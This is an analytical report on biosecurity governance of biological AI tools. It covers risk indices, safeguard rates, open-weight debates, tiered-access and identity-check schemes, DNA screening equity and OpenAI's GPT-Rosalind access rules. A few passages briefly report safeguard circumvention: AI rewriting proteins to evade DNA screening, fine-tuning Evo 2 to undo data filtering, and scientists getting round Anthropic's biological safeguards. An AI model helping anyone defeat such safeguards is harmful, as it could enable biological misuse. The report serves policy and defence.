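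The finding about new viruses needed qualifying within months. Researchers used Evo and its successor Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Chan and colleagues, 16 worked in the laboratory. The researchers had started from a well-studied natural phage, and a later study found that Evo 2's viable phages stay fairly close to known sequences. Designing a human pathogen would be much harder, since it would have to replicate in people, spread between them and get past their immune systems. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

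Someone also has to make and test whatever the AI designs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. AI has made this screening somewhat less reliable. Microsoft researchers found that AI could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software missed them, which prompted work on better detection. In November 2026 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence.

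### The RAND Europe index

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that is the most systematic attempt to identify worrying tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team built it. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design, prediction of pathogens' properties and automated experiments. They found 890 tools through a literature search, another 196 through experts' suggestions and 45 more through a targeted search. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries.

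From these, the team shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier, then picked 57 to assess in depth, covering a variety of tasks, technical designs and possible misuses. These tools came from 24 countries, and most were less than 18 months old at the time of the research. The team scored each tool on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the results.

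Thirteen of the 57 tools (23 per cent) were in the top band, "recommended action". Another 15 warranted case-by-case review, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 (61.5 per cent) were fully open source. The index does not name the tools, but RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says several of the 13 could, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

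The 23 per cent figure describes a hand-picked set of advanced tools, so it cannot be applied to the other thousand or so. The "action" the team recommends is urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools and investment in safeguards and oversight, not a ban. The team leaves cost–benefit analysis to future assessments, so the index measures what a tool might enable without subtracting its benefits to medicine.

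The open-source share also needs careful interpretation, because availability counts towards a tool's score and so made open tools more likely to reach the top band. Chan and colleagues report a more revealing result from the index team, which found no correlation among the 57 tools between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how accessible it was. Developers did not seem to be holding back the more worrying tools.

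The country counts overstate how widely capability has spread, because a single tool is enough to put a country among the 76. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that the United States and China together account for most of the 1,196 models in a newer database. Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland form a second tier, and most other countries contribute only a handful each.

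### How many tools have safeguards?

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard, such as leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data, refusing certain requests or limiting who may use the tool. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* also put the share at under 3 per cent, but added that the most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3 and the protein model ESM3, tended to have more safeguards.

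Epoch AI's newer database shows little change. About 3.2 per cent of its models have a documented safeguard, and more than half of those are general-purpose models from the leading AI companies. Excluding those companies' general-purpose models, the share is 1.4 per cent, or roughly 17 models. Of all the models in the database, 2.5 per cent have a documented risk assessment.

These percentages are less alarming than they would be if most of the tools were dangerous. Nearly half the tools are for engineering proteins or designing small drug-like molecules, and many do nothing that calls for a safeguard. The share of high-risk tools that have safeguards would be a better measure, but the surveys do not report it. The low rate of risk assessment is more troubling, because developers who have never assessed a tool's risks cannot know whether it needs a safeguard.

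Epoch AI also found published weights for only 23 per cent of the models, though 58 per cent came with the code to run them. The 23 per cent figure seems to conflict with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that most biological tools are open-weight. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of these details from papers, so it may have missed some releases.

### Does open release add to the risk?

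The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer cannot withdraw them if the tool proves more dangerous than expected. A company that hosts its model can also look for suspicious behaviour, as Anthropic did before reporting in September 2026 that some scientists had got round its biological safeguards.

Users can also undo safeguards in a model if they have a copy of it. Researchers did this with Evo 2 by training it further on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, a kind that the Arc Institute had excluded from the original training data. According to Chan and colleagues, the altered model gained a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus. Filtering the data did not prevent the model from gaining this ability, though it may still have made this harder. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which filtering a model's training data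 resisted this kind of retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards.

Those who think open release adds little risk argue that a downloaded model does not supply cells, equipment or practice. Active Site's volunteers struggled even with a stocked laboratory and no filters on their AI. They can also point out that the index team saw no need for immediate action on about half of a set of tools chosen for being advanced. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research on both general-purpose models and biological tools and judged it to be at an early stage. Some of them work at Mistral AI and Cohere, which publish model weights and so have an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair because much of the case for danger is extrapolated from what tools can do on a computer.

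The laboratory argument is strongest for beginners and much weaker for trained virologists, who already have the hands-on skills and are the people most able to use a biological tool. For them, the added risk depends on whether the tool would let them do something they could not do before, or do it much faster. There appears to be no trial of trained scientists comparable to Active Site's trial of novices. Presumably very few people have both the skill and the wish to cause a pandemic, but a single success could be catastrophic, so even good average figures would not settle how much harm the tools could enable.

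Bengio and colleagues discuss judging a release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. By that standard, publishing a slightly better version of a tool that anyone can download adds almost no risk. This approach can miss a large increase in risk that builds up through a series of small steps, each acceptable compared with the one before.

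Marginal risk also depends on how easily others could build the same tool. Zakaria is concerned that many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data. But that is also a reason to doubt that withholding a model's weights would achieve much for long. Substitutes for AlphaFold 3, for example, appeared quickly. Withholding a tool may give vaccine makers and DNA suppliers a year or so to prepare. That could be worthwhile for a model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity, but hardly for one that predicts the shape of a parasite's enzyme.

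Open release has benefits as well as risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that without it, communities in low-resource regions could miss out on AI's benefits because they cannot afford to train leading models themselves. Restricting biological tools would also affect medicine everywhere. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND wants to protect the same tools and datasets contributing to some of today's most exciting medical advances.

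### Where AlphaFold fits

Structure prediction is at the low end of these scales. Chan and colleagues rank biological capabilities roughly by difficulty. The easiest is predicting a structure or function, followed by improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, writing a gene or a whole genome, and finally producing a living organism with hazardous properties. AlphaFold 2 belongs at the first step. Knowing a protein's likely shape is not enough to tell whether a virus carrying it would spread or make anyone ill.

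AlphaFold could be of some help in misuse. Protein designers commonly use structure prediction to discard designs that are unlikely to fold properly, and someone designing a toxin could do the same. AlphaFold 3 is somewhat more useful for design because it covers more kinds of molecule. But the help is indirect, and restricting the AlphaFold database now would seriously hinder researchers in lower-income states and have almost no effect on a would-be attacker, who could already have a copy.

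Some tools that are valuable to those researchers raise more serious concerns. A model that predicts immune escape could help a vaccine institute in Dakar or Jakarta, but RAND highlights the same capability among its 13 priority tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has proposed sorting biological tools into four levels of risk so that developers can treat such a model differently from AlphaFold.

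## How would tiered access and identity checks work?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published a detailed, voluntary plan for deciding who may use which biological AI tools. Developers who adopted it would check users more strictly the more easily a tool could be used to do harm, and many tools would need no checks. For the riskier tools, a scientist at a famous university could meet the requirements with documents they already have, while an equally able scientist at a little-known institute would depend on a reviewer's willingness to make allowances.

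### The four risk levels

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, start from the principles that developers should match restrictions to a tool's risk and balance security against fair access for everyone with a legitimate use. To choose a level of restriction, a developer first considers how someone might misuse the tool, using a list of scenarios adapted from the RAND Europe index. The level can then rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs very unlike those in nature, or can work across many kinds of organism.

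| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes from across life, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity, and probably would not work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
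| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what their variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

AlphaFold 2 would presumably sit at level 1, so its database would stay open to everyone.

Above level 1, people using a hosted model would face the checks for downloading a model one level lower, because the developer hosting it can oversee how they use it. No one using a hosted model would therefore face the strictest checks. People who download a level 2 model could share it only with other legitimate users, and those who download a level 3 or 4 model could not share it at all.

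Developers would grade their own tools. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many lack the expertise or money for a full risk assessment, which requires knowledge of both biology and how weapons programmes work. Two developers could easily give similar tools different levels, so a researcher might face an identity check for one but not the other.

### What users would have to show

The checks increase with each level. At level 2, the developer automatically tests the user's email address or phone number, then looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI. An institutional email address would be enough, and membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the user's affiliation might be too. If the developer doesn't know the institution, it can look for a website or other public information.

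At level 3, the developer confirms the user's identity by phone, by video call or with a government-issued document. It also looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or a record with ORCID, a free identifier that links researchers to their published work. If these checks are inconclusive, the developer can accept a reasonable explanation. Users would also complete a course on preventing misuse, if a suitable one exists.

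At Level 4, the developer checks the project itself by looking at grant papers or other proof of funding, confirming that the institution supports or oversees the work, and contacting someone else there who knows about it.

These checks are less strict than those many DNA suppliers apply when a customer orders part of a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers often ask for documents proving that the customer's institution is legitimate and a signature from its biosafety officer, who is responsible for laboratory safety. Carter and Butchello justify the difference by arguing that an AI tool supplies only information, whereas a DNA company ships physical material.

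### Two virologists

Two hypothetical virologists of equal ability each want to download a model. Dr Visser works at a well-known Dutch university. Dr Banda works at an institute in Malawi that opened last year. She spent most of her career in a government diagnostic laboratory, where she seldom had time to publish, and she has no ORCID record. She has no grant because the institute pays for her research from its general budget. Its website is unfinished, and she uses a Gmail address.

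| Check | Dr Visser | Dr Banda | What could rescue Dr Banda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: working email or phone | Passes | Passes | No rescue needed |
| Level 2: affiliation | Passes with a university address | Fails the usual test, with no institutional address or website | An explanation, or a government notice announcing the institute |
| Level 3: identity | Passes | Passes with a passport or video call | No rescue needed |
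| Level 3: place in the scientific community | Passes with publications and an ORCID record | Fails the usual test, with little public record | A conference programme, or an explanation the reviewer accepts |
| Level 4: project | Passes with grant papers and a colleague's confirmation | Fails the funding test | A letter from the director and a call to a colleague |

NTI's lists give options, so an applicant who fails one test can still be approved, and a patient reviewer could approve Dr Banda for all three levels. But software could approve Dr Visser for level 2 in seconds, while a person would have to read Dr Banda's explanation and believe it. At level 4, someone would also have to phone Malawi.

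The person deciding would often have little reason to take that trouble. A developer loses almost nothing by refusing an honest scientist, but could contribute to a disaster by approving the wrong person. Many developers are also small academic groups with no staff for this work. Carter and Butchello warn that some would struggle to maintain even the simple registration at level 2, especially where people change jobs often.

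Dr Banda could register with ORCID in a few minutes, although an empty record would prove little. She can't get a grant as easily, or quickly make her institute's name familiar to a stranger in California or London.

The checks also measure professional standing better than intent. The FBI concluded that a senior scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Someone with that career would have passed the checks for every level of access. The checks would still stop anonymous users and people with no scientific connection, but this example weakens the case for treating a well-known employer as evidence of safety.

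Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, "particularly in the Global South". Several of the people they interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason. All 30 participants whom NTI names work for organisations based in the United States or Europe, so none of them was speaking from an institute like Dr Banda's.

### What DNA suppliers have learned

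Companies that make synthetic DNA have been checking customers for years, so their experience is the best available guide to how identity checks for biological AI tools would work. When an order includes a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA that could help someone build a dangerous agent, a careful supplier asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares guidance on these checks from the US government, the UK government, an industry consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. All four tell suppliers to consider the customer's institution when an order contains a sequence of concern. But suppliers told the researchers that legitimate scientists in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, even when they work at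 well-established universities. Dr Banda's Gmail address would therefore be a poor sign of risk, even though using such an address would often delay an order.

Other checks have similar weaknesses. Sanctions lists produce false matches between people with the same name, especially when the names are from languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Customers asked to explain their orders often write only "research purposes". A reviewer who knows one pathogen well may have little idea what counts as normal work on another.

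The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit that helps suppliers with screening, discovered a bias in its own order form while writing it. An early draft asked every established institution for formal approval of the work, usually from a biosafety officer. Reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no such procedure. IBBIS now lets customers without formal approval provide at least two other kinds of evidence, such as the institution's legal registration or its biosafety training. This is encouraging because it shows that rule-writers can correct a bias once they are told about it, but the correction depended on reviewers who knew those laboratories. Sarah Carter, who co-wrote both this paper and NTI's framework, also relies mainly on reports from suppliers and reviewers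 rather than counts of refused orders.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models with two human experts at verifying customers who order synthetic DNA. The study used 41 profiles of real researchers, each with an invented DNA order. The best model reached the correct verdict about as often as the experts did (90.2 per cent against 89.0 per cent). Each check cost $1.18 when a person reviewed the model's findings, compared with $14.04 when a person worked alone.

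The screeners made the fewest errors on European researchers, possibly because the English-language sources they searched documented those researchers better. The AI models failed to raise a required warning in 15 per cent of email checks on Chinese researchers, compared with under 5 per cent for researchers from elsewhere. In most of these cases, the model let a reputable scientist use a personal address when the rules said to flag it. A stricter model would have scored better on the test but created more trouble for honest people.

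The study probably understates the difficulties of someone like Dr Banda, because it excluded anyone without a findable publication, patent or affiliation. Only 16 of the 41 researchers worked outside the United States, Europe, Australia and China, too few to compare individual lower-income states. Acelas and colleagues warn that people with little online presence face longer reviews or closer scrutiny, and that this could fall disproportionately on researchers in low- and middle-income countries. That is a reasonable inference from how the checks work, though they did not measure it. No one seems to have published refusal rates for DNA orders by country.

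A smaller test suggests that favouring well-documented institutions is bad for security too. Acelas and colleagues gave the models a fake customer whose company had nearly the same name and web address as a real Belgian biotechnology firm. Eight of the ten model set-ups mistook the fake company for the real one, although all ten caught most of the other warning signs. A fraudster posing as a reputable company may therefore pass a check that an honest scientist without an established reputation would fail.

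Customers in rich countries also run into these checks. In June 2025 the US government's standards laboratory, NIST, ordered three pieces of DNA for tests that detect mpox and smallpox. The supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and made NIST go through extra screening. When NIST sent the same order to other suppliers, their procedures differed. The flag was mainly a nuisance for NIST, because a federal laboratory can easily answer a supplier's questions, but a new institute may not have the documents needed to resolve one.

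Checking customers is expensive for suppliers, which gives them another reason to avoid unfamiliar ones. Acelas and colleagues cite an estimate of £73 to check the customer behind each flagged order, compared with 53 pence to screen the DNA sequence. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, and that many in lower-income states have no explicit requirement to screen. If suppliers that screen make ordering too difficult for honest buyers, some of those buyers will presumably go to suppliers that don't, which helps neither research nor security. Zakaria and colleagues want countries and companies to adopt screening in stages, since an all-or-nothing standard would leave many of them outside the system.

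### The GISAID database

GISAID, a database where laboratories share the genomes of influenza and other viruses, already uses a check similar to NTI's level 2. According to Carter and Butchello, scientists must register with an institutional email address and agree to the terms of use before they can see the data.

GISAID shows that researchers around the world will accept registration when the resource is valuable enough, and that access rules can serve poorer countries. It began in 2008, after Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies might turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Its terms require users to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and some of those laboratories value that credit more than complete openness.

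GISAID is weaker evidence that registration is fair. An email rule would exclude the African scientists whom the DNA suppliers described unless the staff made exceptions. There seem to be no published figures on how many applicants GISAID turns away or where they live. GISAID also needs to know only that a user is a plausible scientist, while the developer of an AI tool would need to know much more at levels 3 and 4.

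### Biosecurity Data Levels

A developer can also limit a tool by controlling the data used to train it. On 5 February 2026, *Science* published a proposal to sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the levels and the conditions for using data at each one. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, compares the proposal with NTI's framework.

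| Level | Data covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms | Managed access, with activity logs and limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity and a physical security key |
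| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for the intended use, and work inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance, and further safeguards such as facial recognition |

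The controls would apply only to new data, and data already public would stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to remain at BDL-0. All the restricted categories concern viruses, so the Malaysian team studying the melioidosis bacterium would not need permission.

The case for controlling data is that pathogen experiments are expensive and require expertise, while code and computing power are increasingly easy to get. If a model can't learn what makes a virus more transmissible without results from such experiments, protecting those results might allow developers to publish more models openly. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that this argument assumes models need the experimental results. Some models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision.

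Most working virologists could probably meet the conditions for BDL-1 if registration didn't require an institutional email address. But this level covers a lot of ordinary work. A plant pathologist in Uganda who sequences a new cassava virus would produce BDL-1 data, as would a public health laboratory tracking measles.

BDL-2 would be harder for Dr Banda. A security key is cheap, but someone has to accredit her identity, and the proposal doesn't specify who would do this for a scientist in Malawi. At BDL-3 she would also need approval for her project and a reliable internet connection, because the data would stay in a "trusted research environment", a secure computing system where users send in code and take out only results that pass a check. One suggested safeguard recognises users by how they type and move a mouse, which takes months of records for each person. Another flags access from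 an unexpected country, which could affect a scientist who spends part of the year at a partner university abroad. In practice, BDL-4 might be open only to a few well-known groups and their collaborators.

Trusted research environments could help poorer laboratories, which would not need their own expensive computers. Bloomfield and colleagues say that running such a system is costly and that small laboratories would need support. They propose that the US Congress pay to build one and that user fees help cover its running costs. An institute in Malawi might be unable to afford even a modest fee in dollars unless the operator charged by ability to pay.

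Bloomfield and colleagues also propose protections for researchers that NTI's framework lacks. An independent US board would write clear rules, decisions would have a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to a neutral body. They base this on experience at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data and applicants have almost no way to challenge a refusal. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. Much would depend on who decided what was significant, because an outbreak that kills a few hundred people in one poor country may look minor to officials in Washington even though that is when local scientists need the data.

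None of this exists yet. The proposed board is American, so other countries would need their own rules. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will work in the long run only if all nations with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

### Does hosting widen access?

NTI's main reply to the charge of unfairness is that hosted access can reach more people than open release. Carter and Butchello point out that not everyone who may download a model can use it, because they have to install it, understand the code and pay for suitable processors. A hosted tool needs only a web browser, as Galaxy, a free collection of bioinformatics tools, has shown. Many users of the AlphaFold Server could not have run the model themselves.

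The argument is strongest for the poorest laboratories. If Dr Banda's institute has no computer cluster, the right to download a large model is of little use to her, but a free website would help. Hosting would also spare her some checks, since she could use a level 2 tool without any and a level 4 tool without showing grant papers. Hosting is less attractive to a well-equipped laboratory in India or Brazil that could run the model locally and would rather not depend on a foreign company.

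Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, makes the best case against hosting as a general policy. Researchers often want to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and they normally need the weights to do so. Dr Banda might want to adapt a model to virus strains circulating in Malawi that the developer had never seen. Some hosted services allow fine-tuning, as Carter and Butchello note, but the developer must build that feature and users must hand over their data.

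Cost is another difficulty. Academic groups develop many of these tools, and Rivera, of the University of Virginia, argues that most couldn't afford the servers or the staff to maintain them. Rivera adds that universities reward scientists for releasing open code and models, and that even this recognition took years to win. Running a restricted website is unlikely to earn them much credit toward promotion.

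Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for current biological tools. Experts haven't agreed on which threats it should prevent, and developers are poorly placed to judge which strangers to trust, so identity checks might deepen existing inequalities. This objection is somewhat weaker because the RAND Europe index, published the same month, identified 13 tools for urgent attention, and developers could start with those. But Rivera is right that managed access doesn't suit the many tools that pose little danger, and NTI's framework leaves level 1 tools open.

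Hosting will help poorer researchers only if someone pays for it. Rivera wants US national laboratories, which have the necessary computers and security experience, to build the infrastructure for future high-risk tools. Yet some of NTI's interviewees thought some foreign users would find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. One also said that scientists may not want to identify themselves if their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Many of the intended users may therefore avoid the host that can best afford to provide the service.

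Companies such as Tamarind Bio and Neurosnap already host biological AI tools, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lets developers require users to register. These services weren't designed to prevent biological misuse, and free access for researchers in poor countries isn't their main purpose. A free, international platform for the riskier biological tools remains a proposal.

### Making the checks fairer

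The simplest remedy is to have a person review any application that an automated check would reject. DNA suppliers already do this, and one of NTI's interviewees recommended it for AI tools. Human review costs money, but AI could offset some of the cost. If a model can collect the evidence on a typical applicant for about 23 cents, as in the study by Acelas and colleagues, reviewers can spend more of their time on people like Dr Banda. Reviewers would need instructions to do so, since a company could just as easily keep the savings and reject the hard cases.

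Reviewers can also check identity separately from reputation. Dr Banda can prove who she is with a passport and a video call, even if no one has heard of her institute. Carter and colleagues suggest that DNA suppliers make more use of commercial identity services and of DigiLocker, India's digital document service, particularly for customers from less established institutions. Banks routinely use this kind of technology, but DNA suppliers have seldom adopted it. An identity check can't show that Dr Banda needs a particular tool, but it would make her harder to confuse with an impostor.

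Published criteria would let applicants know what to prepare and make unequal treatment easier to spot. IBBIS has put its forms and guidance online for anyone to use. No equivalent standard exists for biological AI tools, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic set their own terms for trusted-access programmes. Carter and colleagues propose a worldwide minimum standard for DNA orders that would set what a supplier must verify but let the evidence vary. A scientist might show a licence for work with modified DNA, for example, or other evidence if their country does not issue such licences. The same approach would suit AI tools well, because applicants could submit different documents and the check would remain as strict.

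Another proposal, modelled on All of Us, is to approve researchers once and let them use the approval everywhere. All of Us is a US government programme that links people's genomes to their medical records. Rivera explains that its users complete training and agree to a code of conduct, after which they can start new projects without applying again. Carter and colleagues similarly suggest attaching verified identities to ORCID records. This would save Dr Banda from explaining herself to every developer, but a single refusal could also shut her out of every tool that relies on the approval. All of Us also requires each user's institution to sign a contract accepting responsibility for what its users do, which could be difficult for a new institute with no lawyer.

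A regional body, such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, could help with that first approval by confirming that Dr Banda's institute exists and does the work it describes. NTI's level 2 check already allows membership of a relevant group as evidence, so a developer could accept this confirmation without changing the framework. Carter and colleagues raise the broader idea of independent certifiers. No regional body seems to be doing this for biological AI tools yet. One that did would need safeguards, since an organisation that answers to governments might be slow to vouch for a scientist whom one of them dislikes.

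Free or cheap use matters as much as any of these changes, because passing a check is little help to someone who can't pay for the tool. One NTI participant stressed this, and Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide free or low-cost computing to developers who manage access responsibly. DeepMind chose to make the AlphaFold Server free for non-commercial work, but no rule requires other developers to do the same.

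NTI knew these problems were unsolved before it published the framework. Its slides for a National Academies workshop, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), listed ways to establish the legitimacy of "otherwise unknown users" as something managed access still needed. IBBIS's forms are a start, but they are for DNA rather than AI.

### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

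The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an Oslo-based organisation that funds vaccine development, may be the first to try many of these remedies together. It wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, and is planning an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine to help. Wahome's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes the platform as combining data from many sources, including genomic surveillance and models of how epidemics spread. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* likens it to a ChatGPT for vaccine developers.

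Like other tools for vaccine design, the engine could be misused, so CEPI plans to control access. Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will face stricter verification for riskier data and tools. The same controls will protect patients' records, human genomes and companies' trade secrets. People who need the full range of data and tools will have legal agreements with CEPI and its partners.

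CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a workshop on the engine and similar tools in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026. Participants asked that decisions about whom to trust take account of local circumstances and follow the principle of equitable access. They also wanted the bodies overseeing those decisions to be representative, transparent and trusted. These requests go further than NTI's call for flexible criteria, because they cover who makes the decisions as well as what evidence is accepted. A Malawian reviewer, for example, would be more likely than a Dutch one to know that Dr Banda's institute is real.

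CEPI has also promised to define clear, objective criteria in advance, which could conflict with the request to consider local circumstances. For example, requiring every user to have an institutional email address is clear and objective, but it would exclude many of the people CEPI wants to reach. CEPI could reconcile the two aims by asking every user the same questions and accepting different evidence from different countries, as Carter and colleagues propose for DNA orders. It has not yet published criteria detailed enough to show whether it will.

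The engine can't help anyone yet, since Carter and Olsen describe its technical development as just beginning. It is part of CEPI's five-year strategy, which starts in 2027. Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million for the strategy in September 2026, according to CEPI (2026). Ethiopia also promised to continue its financial support, so at least one low-income African country has a stake as a funder as well as a future user. The pledges cover CEPI's whole programme, and the announcement didn't include a figure for the engine.

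## Whom do AI companies already turn away?

Companies that sell general-purpose models already control access much as NTI has proposed for biological AI tools. By late 2026, OpenAI offered its strongest biology model only to organisations it had vetted. Anthropic refused customers from a list of countries and blocked many biology questions from everyone else. A few developers of biological AI tools have also withheld whole models or some of the training data. Some of these restrictions name countries, while others apply everywhere but are harder for a small institute in a poor country to satisfy.

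### OpenAI's rules for GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a version of OpenAI's general-purpose models adapted for the life sciences. It can summarise research, analyse genetic data, run biological software and help plan experiments. When it launched in April 2026, only business customers in the United States could apply to use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI then widened access in stages.

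| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI offered | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | A preview of GPT-Rosalind | Qualified business customers in the United States |
| 29 May | Free use for biodefence projects | Qualified teams anywhere |
| 29 May | Access for public health and biodefence agencies | Selected US and allied government bodies |
| Early June | A wider preview | Eligible organisations worldwide |
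| 11 September | Full release, with published prices from 5 October | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| 15 October | Free seats for academic laboratories | Laboratories at US universities |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access, each with its own application review. The Discovery tier offers an older model, under stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as analysing data and interpreting laboratory protocols. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. An organisation with Discovery approval must go through another review to move up, and it needs separate permission to connect the model to its own software through the API.

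Two of these offers depend on where the applicant is. A laboratory at an American university can apply for free seats, while one in Kampala or São Paulo must apply for the paid service or propose a biodefence project. A health ministry in a country that isn't a US ally can't use the government route, although the biodefence programme welcomes government-affiliated teams. With the academic plan, OpenAI is restricting a subsidy rather than the model itself, perhaps because it finds American universities easier to verify. For a laboratory that can't afford the paid service, though, the effect is much the same as restricting the model.

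### What an applicant has to show

Dr Banda, the hypothetical virologist at a new institute in Malawi, could apply for GPT-Rosalind, but she would have difficulty meeting the conditions, which suit a much larger organisation. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview period, requires a process for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse and a named person responsible for safety. The applicant must also have "enterprise-grade" computer security and limit access to people with a defined need. The person who submits the form must then pass a government ID check.

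A drug company already has departments for all this. Dr Banda's director could write a misconduct policy in a week and name a safety lead, but proper computer security costs money every year. OpenAI has removed one obstacle by offering to manage the workspace for organisations without an enterprise account, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

The biodefence programme would suit Dr Banda better, since it is free and covers outbreak modelling, disease surveillance and vaccine development. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites universities, non-profits and small companies to submit focused, technically credible proposals, and favours those that plan to share their results. But OpenAI warns that it can't give detailed feedback on proposals it turns down. If it rejected hers, she might never learn whether the reviewers disliked the science or had doubts about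 an unfamiliar institute.

OpenAI also runs a separate scheme for organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets more modest entry requirements: a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. But the contract requires the customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the terms. OpenAI may also suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. A company would want such terms for a service that could contribute to a disaster, but they give the customer none of the guaranteed deadlines or appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for pathogen data.

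Many researchers in lower-income states will find it easier to get ordinary ChatGPT for free. In November 2026, OpenAI promised in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* to give free access to up to 200,000 researchers worldwide, starting with 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible academic institution in a supported country and have published in the past three years, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Dr Banda has so few publications that even this application might fail.

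### Has OpenAI approved anyone in a lower-income state?

OpenAI names no approved organisation based in a lower-income state in its main announcements. The launch partners included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, all American. When OpenAI opened the preview worldwide in June, its example of a new customer was Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. This is weak evidence about whom OpenAI has approved, because companies publicise their most famous customers, and a university in Nairobi or Dhaka could have approval without appearing in a press release. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of applications and approvals by country.

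CEPI, the Oslo-based vaccine funder, is the approved organisation with the closest connection to poorer countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that CEPI would use the model in its work on epidemic vaccines, including for an Ebola outbreak then under way. If that speeds up a vaccine, people in the affected countries will benefit whether or not their own scientists have access to the model.

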